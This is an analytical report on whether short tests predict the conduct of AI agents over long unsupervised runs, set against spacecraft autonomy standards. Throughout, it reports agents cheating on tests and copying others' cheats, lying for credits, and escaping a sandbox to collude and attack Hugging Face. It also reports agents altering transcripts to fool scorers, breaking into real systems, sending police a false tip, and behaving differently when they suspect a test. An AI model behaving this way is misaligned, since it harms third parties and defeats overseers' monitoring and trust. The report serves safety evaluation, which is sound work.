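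When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record also raised the cheating rate in other models, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

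A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had not seen any example. Vaid traced this to one harmless-looking sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 agents that received this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated. When the sentence was missing, four of 68 team agents cheated. A scenario test that leaves out a single line of the real instructions could therefore give a badly misleading result.

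Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked well when the cheat had not been marked as accepted in the record, with 20 percent of agents cheating. When it had been marked as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, but the cheat also shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

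The result also matters for an agent working alone, because the agent reads its own record. When the record showed an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when the record showed it as a teammate's.

Cheating also carried over to new work. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Restarting removed most of this effect, but a faulty fact in an agent's notes survives a restart.

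Vaid also planted one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while other agents cheated 2 percent of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

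Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even if those cases were independent, the result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 percent. Models may also rank differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Each agent had at most 20 tool calls and the networks ran for five rounds, so the experiments show how quickly cheating can spread but not whether it would last for weeks.

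### A simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether an agent could keep performing well over a long series of easy decisions. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A run can use over 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, could not restock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

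Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these collapses and when the context window filled up. As in the filler experiment by Arike and colleagues, the content of the history seems to have mattered more than its length. A tester therefore can't assume that a run is safe just because it fits inside the window.

Later models earn far more. *Vending-Bench 2* extends the job to a simulated year, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an average balance of about $8,000. But the average does not show how many runs went badly wrong, which matters more to an operator who plans only one run.

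### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

The towns in *Emergence World* ran for 15 days in real time, much longer than the other experiments. In four towns, all ten agents used the same model, and a fifth town mixed the four models. The agents had over 120 tools and three kinds of memory: a log of events, a diary and a record of their relationships. They could vote on new laws and had to keep up their energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

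Akkil and colleagues counted crimes from agents' use of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. They checked lies separately against the town's accounts. In most of the confirmed lies, an agent begging others for credits said it had none when it did.

| Model | Alive after 15 days, own town | Crimes per 1,000 actions, own town | Crimes per 1,000 actions, mixed town | Confirmed false claims of having no credits, own town |
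|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 53 | 42 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The Claude town was stable, passed many laws and had no crime, but it also had the most confirmed lies. The Grok town had fewer, but all its agents were dead within four days, and both towns produced roughly one confirmed lie a day. An operator who monitored only the prohibited tools would have recorded no violations in the Claude town.

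The GPT-5-mini agents all died, even though they broke few rules. Agents could die only by being voted out or running out of energy, and the agents in this town never voted, so they must have run out of energy. A test that checks only for misconduct would miss this kind of failure.

In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes rose almost in a straight line over the whole 15 days, so the agents were breaking the rules at a roughly constant rate (a flat hazard rate) rather than drifting. A test of a day or two in the same town would probably have revealed the rule-breaking.

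Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived, and two Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 crimes. Grok agents committed crimes there at less than a tenth of their rate in their own town, while Claude agents committed three, compared with none in theirs. Akkil and colleagues take these differences as evidence that agents adopt the norms of those around them. The drop among Grok agents is large enough to take seriously, but a single Claude agent committed all three of the Claude crimes.

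The published figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say the overall pattern held, but they chose which run to present as representative. They used cheap models rather than each company's best, and describe the results as illustrations rather than a ranking. They also work for Emergence AI, which sells agent systems and built the platform, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that short tests are not enough.

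### How short a test can be

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and that their eventual outcomes were more or less fixed by then. If this held in general, an operator could supervise only the first week of a three-week run.

Five towns are too few to establish this pattern, which the team noticed after the runs had ended and did not use to forecast new ones. In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, so a forecast from the first few days would have been much too high. Watching for a week also reveals nothing about an event that first happens later, such as a password expiring on day 15. Even if the pattern is real, it does not help an operator who has only one-hour tests, because it requires a week (168 hours) of observation.

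*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports that when agents kept writing to their own memory, their runs ended at one of two extremes, and the first few steps determined which. Many short tests would be more informative about such failures than a few long ones, because each new start is another chance to go wrong. The Patriot missile system's clock error was different because it took about 20 hours to cause harm, however the run began.

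A short test can also start from partway through a long run. The operator could supervise a few long pilot runs, save the agent's files and history at intervals, and start one-hour tests from those saved states. Most of the experiments on drift start instead from states that the experimenters invented, and agents may respond differently to these. In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. Tests that start from invented states could therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

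Such tests measure what an agent does after something has gone wrong, but not how often things go wrong, and an operator needs to know both. Menon and colleagues had to give the newer models a history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, because the newer models did not drift by themselves. If each of 99 summaries in a three-week run has a 1 percent chance of losing a rule for good, a test with a single summary would find the rule intact 99 percent of the time, but the full run would have about a 63 percent chance of losing it. If an agent without the rule breaks it 40 percent of the time, as in Chen's check, a request that tests the rule at the end of the run has about a 25 percent chance of leading to a violation.

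## What AI agents have done outside the test

Unlike most experiments on drift, records of agents at work usually involve real files, websites and customers, and some cover long runs. But nobody scores most of this work as it happens, so the records include only the failures that someone noticed.

### Ten days on one research problem

The Salesforce trial is one of the best-documented long runs that went well. Nijkamp and colleagues asked their agent to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The finding was that training collapses if the model learns from attempts made by a much older version of itself, and that a statistical correction prevents this. Over ten days, the agent ran about 40 experiments on two sizes of model and handed smaller jobs to more than 400 worker sessions.

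The team judged the run by whether it reproduced the finding, and it did. Training collapsed at both sizes without the correction and held steady with it. This is a strong check because the team knew the right answer in advance, but few three-week jobs have a known answer to check against. The agent's last comparison, between the full method and a simpler one, is weaker evidence. It favoured the full method only after four redesigns of the tasks, and each redesign was another chance to get the expected answer.

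A person who checked in once a day and a separate AI session both corrected the agent. The AI session read the plans and evidence with no memory of the conversation that had produced them. In 30 reviews, it made seven critical findings. It found, for instance, that a planned set of tasks could be passed without solving them, and that a rule for stopping an experiment would have compared one training run with a temporary dip in another.

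If each of the seven critical findings was an error that would have ruined the work, the agent made one every 34 hours. At that rate, an agent without a reviewer would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 504 hours. The trial is therefore evidence about the agent and its reviewer together. Nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed, and the successful reproduction rules out only those large enough to change the result.

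In other long runs, too, something other than the agent checked the work. Lean checked every line of the 11-day Fermat proof, and Holloran reviewed the output of the fleet of coding agents that ran for five months. Business runs are harder to judge. In Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial, the agent that billed strangers for work it had not done would have looked profitable if those strangers had paid.

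### Agents that joined forces

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

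Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

A short test of a single agent could not have shown this. The agents achieved some things only because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the attack began more than two days after the first message. But OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes plenty of warning signs in earlier runs.

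| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in a shared software service, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service during a test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, restricted access and resumed testing |
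| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

In early July, staff treated the outage as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered.

These warnings came from logs, alerts and an outage rather than test scores. One of the first agents to probe the service, on 8 May, had a spreadsheet task it could not complete because the files were online. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the agent failed the task, not that it probed the service.

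The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. It is better evidence of how long people can take to react, because OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call but did not notice the attack until six days after it had ended.

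### Real systems taken for a simulation

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

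In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It then attacked the company in four runs.

Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe, though they had found milder versions. For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

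The length of the runs mattered too. Claude Mythos 5 committed to its plan at action 67, but a second model began probing its target's neighbours at action 764, and Claude Opus 4.7 first came across the real company at action 1,816. A test that stopped after 100 actions could have caught only the first. An agent with an impossible task may try legitimate approaches for a thousand actions before it tries anything else, so the delay does not mean that the other two models drifted.

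The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem. Testers could therefore find it without thousands of runs, provided they used this kind of scenario.

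### A false tip and a 72-day delay

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on real websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified did little harm.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented witness account. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia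 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

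An hour-long test could have revealed this failure if it had included such a page. The delay in noticing it is more worrying for the operator, because a three-week run that started on the same day would have ended seven weeks before anyone noticed. The earliest of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

In most of the October cases, Anthropic saw what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face followed the same pattern. Over three weeks, an agent is likely to meet some tasks it cannot complete as given, for example because a password has expired or a file is missing. Tests in which every task has a solution leave out the situation that led to most of these incidents. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands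 of turns, and groups of agents to its checks.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

Test results are a weaker guide to real use when an AI system can tell that it is being tested. In the simplest case, it behaves better because it thinks someone is watching. Suppose the operator's agent recognises half of the 1,000 one-hour tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do at work. Then only the other 500 tests count as evidence, and the guaranteed chance of finishing the three-week run drops from 22 percent to 5 percent. If the agent recognises 90 percent of the tests, the guaranteed chance is less than one in a million.

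Developers can partly measure test recognition because models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Claude Opus 4.6 did this and then behaved somewhat better. Upstox, an Indian broker that runs a news service, quotes Anthropic's 2026 risk report as describing a "moderate effect" on the model's conduct. Anthropic still concluded that test recognition was not hiding important problems in that model, partly because it had also observed the model in pilot use and examined its internal activity.

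Anthropic was less confident about Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. Anthropic gave the model staged opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime, but did not report full results because the model often remarked that the scenes were tests. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised tests without mentioning it, because they were all variants of three stories. Nine months later, the same model sent the false murder tip. The full results might not have predicted that, and could have provided little reassurance.

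A model can also behave worse when it thinks the systems or people it deals with aren't real. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of its runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, it reasoned as if the whole environment were simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people it encountered as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real.

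The January-to-July incidents happened on the real internet, so real surroundings don't ensure that the model acts safely. During the incident with the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When the researchers restarted the model from points in that run and made the evidence of a real environment clearer, it acknowledged the possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

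Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. On that view, the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation was partly an excuse. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but notes that models do much of their training in simulated environments and may therefore lean towards that conclusion when unsure.

An operator therefore cannot correct for a model's ability to recognize tests by just adding a safety margin. Test results are too optimistic if the model behaves better in tests, but they may be too pessimistic if it behaves worse because it treats the scenario as fake, unless it treats real work the same way. The same model may do both in different scenarios.

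### Replaying and imitating real cases

A tester can make a scenario more realistic by taking it from a real run. Anthropic restarted nine models from just before the harmful actions in three of its incidents and checked whether each model took the harmful action on the next turn. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were newer than the models in the incidents.

| Model that continued the run | Stopped or chose a milder action: Mythos 5 incident | Internal model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
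|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the second incident, although a tester who replayed only the first would have rated it the safest of the three models in the table. These percentages don't estimate how often the newer models would cause such an incident themselves, because each replay lasted only one turn and those models were continuing a history that another model had written.

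Replays can also show how much a good outcome depended on luck. In the second incident, the internal research model eventually identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the original run alone made the model look more cautious than it was.

The alternative is to simulate a case from the beginning. In the 150-run simulations, Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, and Claude Mythos 5 in 82 percent. In the UK institute's exercise on the real internet, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 21 percent of runs, about a quarter of its rate in the simulation, but the exercises and their definitions of misconduct differed. In the simulation, another AI system was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which Anthropic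 warns probably raised the rates.

The simulated rates were also a poor guide to which models had caused incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the seven incident runs and did severe harm in 22 percent of its simulated runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was not involved in any of the four incidents, but it did severe harm in 39 percent of its simulated runs. Chance and differences in exposure could explain this, since the open connection affected only some of the tests.

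Incidents in actual use depend on two numbers:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

Replays and simulations estimate how the model behaves in risky situations, but not how often those situations arise, which can vary enormously. Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The UK institute saw unsanctioned actions roughly 5,000 times as often, mainly because few of Anthropic's runs combined an open connection with a task that pushed the model to use it. If an operator's estimate of how often such situations arise is wrong by a factor of 100, the forecast will be wrong by the same factor, even if the operator has measured the model's behaviour in them carefully.

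System cards contain similar gaps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. Monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its individual responses. In staged coding sessions that started from a prepared history, it behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time.

The monitoring figure is a rate per response, so the chance of at least one such action over a long run can be much higher. If the operator's agent produces one response for each of about 23,700 tool calls in a three-week run, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 2.4 such actions and a 91 percent chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower, since 0.01 percent is only an upper limit on what the monitoring found. Many of the actions may also be harmless.

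None of these comparisons involves a forecast made in advance and then checked against later use. They show how far test results can differ from records of use, but not which kind of test predicts best. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

### Failures that nobody found

Records of use can cover far more time than any test programme, but their value as evidence depends on how well they are searched for failures. Anthropic's first search, of the 141,006 runs, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

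Suppose that people or monitors detect a fraction d of all failures, and that each failure is equally likely to be detected. If the true rate is λ and the record covers T hours, the expected number of failures found is

d × λ × T

If monitoring detects a fraction d of failures and the hazard rate is constant, T hours with no known failure provide only as much evidence as d × T hours of perfectly monitored operation. For an operator whose agents have worked for 100,000 hours with no known failure, in conditions like those of the planned run, that is d × 100,000 hours.

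| Share of failures detected | Equivalent hours with perfect detection | Guaranteed chance of finishing 504 hours (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 98.5% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 97% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 86% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 22% |

If only 1 percent of failures are detected, a clean record of over 11 years of agent time is no stronger evidence than the 1,000 one-hour tests. Undetected failures also distort records that contain known failures. An operator who knows of five failures in the 100,000 hours and ignores the undetected ones would estimate about a 97.5 percent chance of finishing the three-week run. If the five are a tenth of all failures, the chance is 78 percent, and if they are a hundredth, it is 8 percent.

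The detection rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many incidents the search missed. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but even a search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. The known incidents are also probably easier to find than the unknown ones, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

Monitors can fail systematically. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the transcripts. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions. A separate check, which blocks risky actions in Claude Code, would have stopped 66 percent of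 Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. Anthropic suspects the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise.

Monitors may catch some kinds of failure more often than others, so dividing the number of known failures by an average detection rate will underestimate the kinds they tend to miss. The logs may also be wrong. In the OpenAI incident, agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

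A large record also mixes different systems. The four Claude incidents involved four models, and by September Anthropic had newer ones that did better in most of its replays and simulations. Hours logged by the old models may make a new one look worse than it is, or hide a problem that only the new one has. Many records also consist mostly of short runs. The operator cannot tell from a total of 141,006 runs how many reached action 1,816, where Claude Opus 4.7 came across its real target. To estimate the risk in week three, the operator needs to know how many hours agents have spent in the third week of a run.

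Outsiders also see only what companies choose to publish. In September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour during training or testing, including made-up data and attempts to hide mistakes. It promised to disclose such cases more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Platformer points out that no rule had required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and has called on the companies to log them systematically.

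The number of published incidents is a bad way to compare suppliers, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The operator could ask each supplier how many transcripts it searched, how long the runs were, and how many known failures its monitors missed.

The operator can also measure the monitor's detection rate directly by planting realistic failures in a copy of the agent's logs and counting how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds all 20 planted failures, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 86 percent of failures of that kind.

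## Spacecraft that must survive without ground contact

People could have stopped the agents in the incidents above as soon as they noticed a problem, but controllers of a deep-space craft sometimes can't step in at all. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. During this solar conjunction, nobody can reliably send commands to a craft there for about two weeks. Engineers therefore decide before launch how long a craft must be able to operate without ground contact.

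### Days alone as a requirement

European space agencies and manufacturers write common engineering standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025) sets out what an uncrewed craft must do so that people on the ground can operate it. The standard includes two minimum periods that the craft must be able to go without ground contact, and each mission sets the length of each in days.

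- **Normal work.** The craft must carry on with its job for the whole period, including after any fault that its designers meant it to work through. For deep-space missions, the period is typically ten days plus the longest conjunction.
- **Safe mode.** If the craft has a serious fault that it cannot repair, it must survive in a reduced state. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends at least the longest conjunction plus ten days.

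With a two-week conjunction, each period is 24 days, slightly longer than the operator's three-week (504-hour) run. The extra ten days presumably allow for a ground station breaking down or controllers needing time to work out what went wrong.

The craft's command schedule and its storage for engineering data must also last for the first period. Outside critical phases, no situation may require ground controllers to respond in less than a set number of hours. The craft also has a timer that starts a preset recovery if no command arrives for too long, since its receiver may have failed.

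ECSS treats the craft's freedom to make decisions separately, in four levels.

| Level | What the craft does without the ground |
|---|---|
| E1 | Very little: people control it in real time, and it stores some commands for safety |
| E2 | Carries out a schedule that people planned and sent in advance |
| E3 | Responds to events, using procedures stored on board |
| E4 | Pursues goals and changes its own plans to reach them |

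A spacecraft at level E2 can work alone for weeks without making its own decisions, but an AI agent with a broad three-week assignment would be at level E4 throughout.

ECSS also requires the functions that detect failures to be independent of those that run the craft normally. For example, the software that checks which way the craft is pointing might use different sensors from the software that steers it. The craft should deal with each failure at the lowest level possible, pass on only what it cannot handle there, and turn to the ground only as a last resort.

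### What safe mode has to guarantee

Safe mode is a state of reduced operation that a spacecraft enters by itself after a fault and can hold until people respond. ECSS requires it to protect the spacecraft for much longer than ground controllers need to react, and to keep a radio link open so that they can begin repairs.

The craft must be able to reach safe mode from any starting condition. It may use some saved data, such as the Earth's position, but not values left over from its earlier activity. In agent terms, safe mode must work whatever state the run has accumulated. Once the craft starts entering safe mode, only a high-priority hardware command may interrupt the process, and only the ground can return the craft to normal work. If the craft can't reach safe mode, it falls back on survival mode, in which radio contact may be intermittent and recovery is much harder.

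*Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), from Goddard Space Flight Center, one of NASA's main centres for building science satellites, adds that the fault that triggers safe mode must not be able to disable it. Safe mode should also use as little hardware as possible, because complexity usually makes it less dependable.

### How long engineers test

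ECSS sets how many days a spacecraft must survive without ground contact, but it doesn't prescribe how much testing would prove that it can. Goddard recommends running the complete flight and ground software in realistic conditions, without interruption or error, for at least 72 hours on missions in NASA's two most cautious risk classes, 48 hours in the third class and 36 in the fourth. It also advises planetary missions to consider longer tests.

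According to the guidelines, only long tests can detect problems such as memory leaks, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. Frequent restarts during testing may hide such problems. Goddard chose the number of hours by asking senior engineers and drawing on 15 years of practice.

Counted only as failure-free hours, a 72-hour test is almost worthless for this purpose. The formula for zero failures guarantees only about a one-in-26-billion chance of getting through 24 days. For electronics, Goddard recommends 1,000 hours of operation before launch, with no failure in the last 350, but even that would guarantee only a 1 percent chance of lasting 504 hours. The uninterrupted test is useful because it can reveal faults that grow with running time. Even the 36-hour version could have exposed the Patriot's clock error. Engineers have to base the rest of their confidence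 on the design of the craft and on limiting what it does while alone.

### Two weeks behind the Sun

Hot gas around the Sun can garble radio signals, and a garbled command could make a spacecraft do something nobody intended. NASA therefore stops sending commands to Mars during a conjunction. In 2021 the pause lasted from 2 to 16 October.

Controllers sent each craft its instructions beforehand. The Perseverance and Curiosity rovers stayed parked, and the Ingenuity helicopter stayed on the ground. Teams switched off some instruments but left others running, including weather and radiation sensors, cameras that watched for dust devils, and a seismometer on the InSight lander. The orbiters kept collecting data and relayed some of it to Earth.

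Almost all of this work consisted of measurements. A bad weather reading does less harm than a bad drive because scientists can discard the reading but can't undo the drive. An operator could similarly limit an agent to work that can be discarded, for example by letting it read server logs and draft repairs but not carry them out until someone returns. This would sharply reduce both the risk and the benefit of leaving the agent running.

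Controllers also try to begin a conjunction with a healthy spacecraft, but this isn't always possible. In early 2013, memory errors prevented Curiosity's main computer from turning off for a routine battery recharge. Controllers switched the rover to its backup computer, which left it without a dependable spare just before a conjunction. Unlike NASA, an operator whose AI agent has just had a fault can postpone the unsupervised run.

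### The files that disabled Spirit

The Spirit rover was in daily contact with Earth when it failed. It landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and broke down on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson trace the failure to commercial software that managed the rover's files. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Reeves was the architect of Spirit's flight software and Neilson was the lead engineer for its fault protection.

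Spirit stored its files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Whenever the computer started, the software built a map of these files in working memory. Deleting a file only marked its entry as deleted, so the map still reserved room for it. The map's size therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, not on the current number.

The map started with 256 kilobytes and took another 256 whenever it ran out. Spirit normally had over four megabytes of free working memory, enough for about 16 such increases. The developers had mistakenly set no limit on the map's growth. Because of another wrong setting, the software silently suspended any task that requested memory when none was left, instead of returning an error.

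On sol 18, calibrating a mirror in one of Spirit's instruments created many new files, and the memory ran out. A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, as designed. But the restart rebuilt the same oversized map from flash, so the next attempt to create a file caused the same failure. Restarting never cleared Spirit's accumulated state, as it would have cleared the Patriot's clock error.

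The suspended task had also locked the file system. The shutdown routine waited indefinitely for the lock to open, so the rover stayed on overnight and drained its batteries. At first the team blamed the lost signals on bad weather at the ground station in Australia, and it did not see evidence of the restarts until sol 20. That day the team ordered a shutdown, but fifty minutes later Spirit responded to a command, which showed that it was still running. Early the next morning, a separate circuit disconnected the batteries before they ran flat.

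On sol 21 the team repeatedly sent a command for what it called crippled mode. The rover's hardware handles this command without software, by setting a marker that the software reads when it starts. Spirit then used a small, empty file system in working memory instead of its flash memory. It could now shut down, but the marker was lost whenever the power went off, so the team had to resend the command each morning. On sol 27 the team deleted files left over from the journey to Mars, and on sol 32 it erased the flash memory completely. Science resumed the next day.

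Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, the mission "may well have been lost". If the fault had struck during a conjunction, nobody could have sent the command to enter that mode for about two weeks. A software update in April 2004 let the rover enter it by itself after repeated restarts.

### Warnings in the test data

Spirit's developers had tested it extensively without seeing this failure. Reeves and Neilson do not list how long each test ran, but the memory readings from one operational rehearsal span about five days. They doubt that anything except a longer rehearsal would have exposed it. They write that a rehearsal of more than 11 sols was impractical on a project that had three years to get from concept to launch.

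The rehearsals also created fewer files, and fewer kinds of files, than the real mission. Spirit had collected files throughout its seven-month flight, so it began its first sol with more than the test computers held. Even a longer rehearsal might have missed the problem if it started with too few files.

The team had three warnings that it did not follow up.

- The readings from the five-day rehearsal showed free memory shrinking. Nobody analysed them until after the failure, because other work had higher priority.
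- Some developers knew that the file software could keep claiming memory. They planned to measure how much it used and then correct the settings, but never finished.
- Spirit had sent readings of its free memory since launch, in a format that the usual analysis tools did not handle. Few people knew about the readings, and nobody examined them before the failure.

JPL also had a rule against claiming memory after startup, but enforced it only for code that it had written itself.

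The five-day rehearsal ended too early for the failure to occur, but it did show the trend behind it. An operator can look for similar trends in an agent's tests. If an agent adds three gigabytes of files in a day and the disk has 50 gigabytes free, a three-week run will probably fill the disk, even if the agent passed every test. Such a forecast requires someone to record the quantity and check it. ECSS now requires spacecraft to report how much memory and processor time their software uses.

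After the failure, the controllers decided that they would stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. The April update also removed the entries for deleted files. Reeves and Neilson consider a fixed limit on the map's memory the correct solution, but the team decided against it. The limit might have led to other behaviour that nobody had explored, and testing it would have delayed the update too long for a rover with a limited life.

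### An AI planner that stopped within a day

Spirit mostly carried out instructions from Earth, but five years earlier NASA had given the Deep Space 1 probe much more freedom. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the Remote Agent, software that ran the probe by pursuing goals, as at ECSS's level E4. A planner worked out a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a third program diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The Remote Agent was an older kind of AI system, with rules and models that engineers wrote by hand.

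Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, point out that nobody could step in once the planner had produced a plan, so testing had to cover many possible plans and faults. But the most realistic test equipment ran no faster than real time, and on one such system the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The team tried the widest range of faults on cheap simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time, and the likeliest faults on more realistic equipment. On the most realistic systems, they tested little beyond the normal plan.

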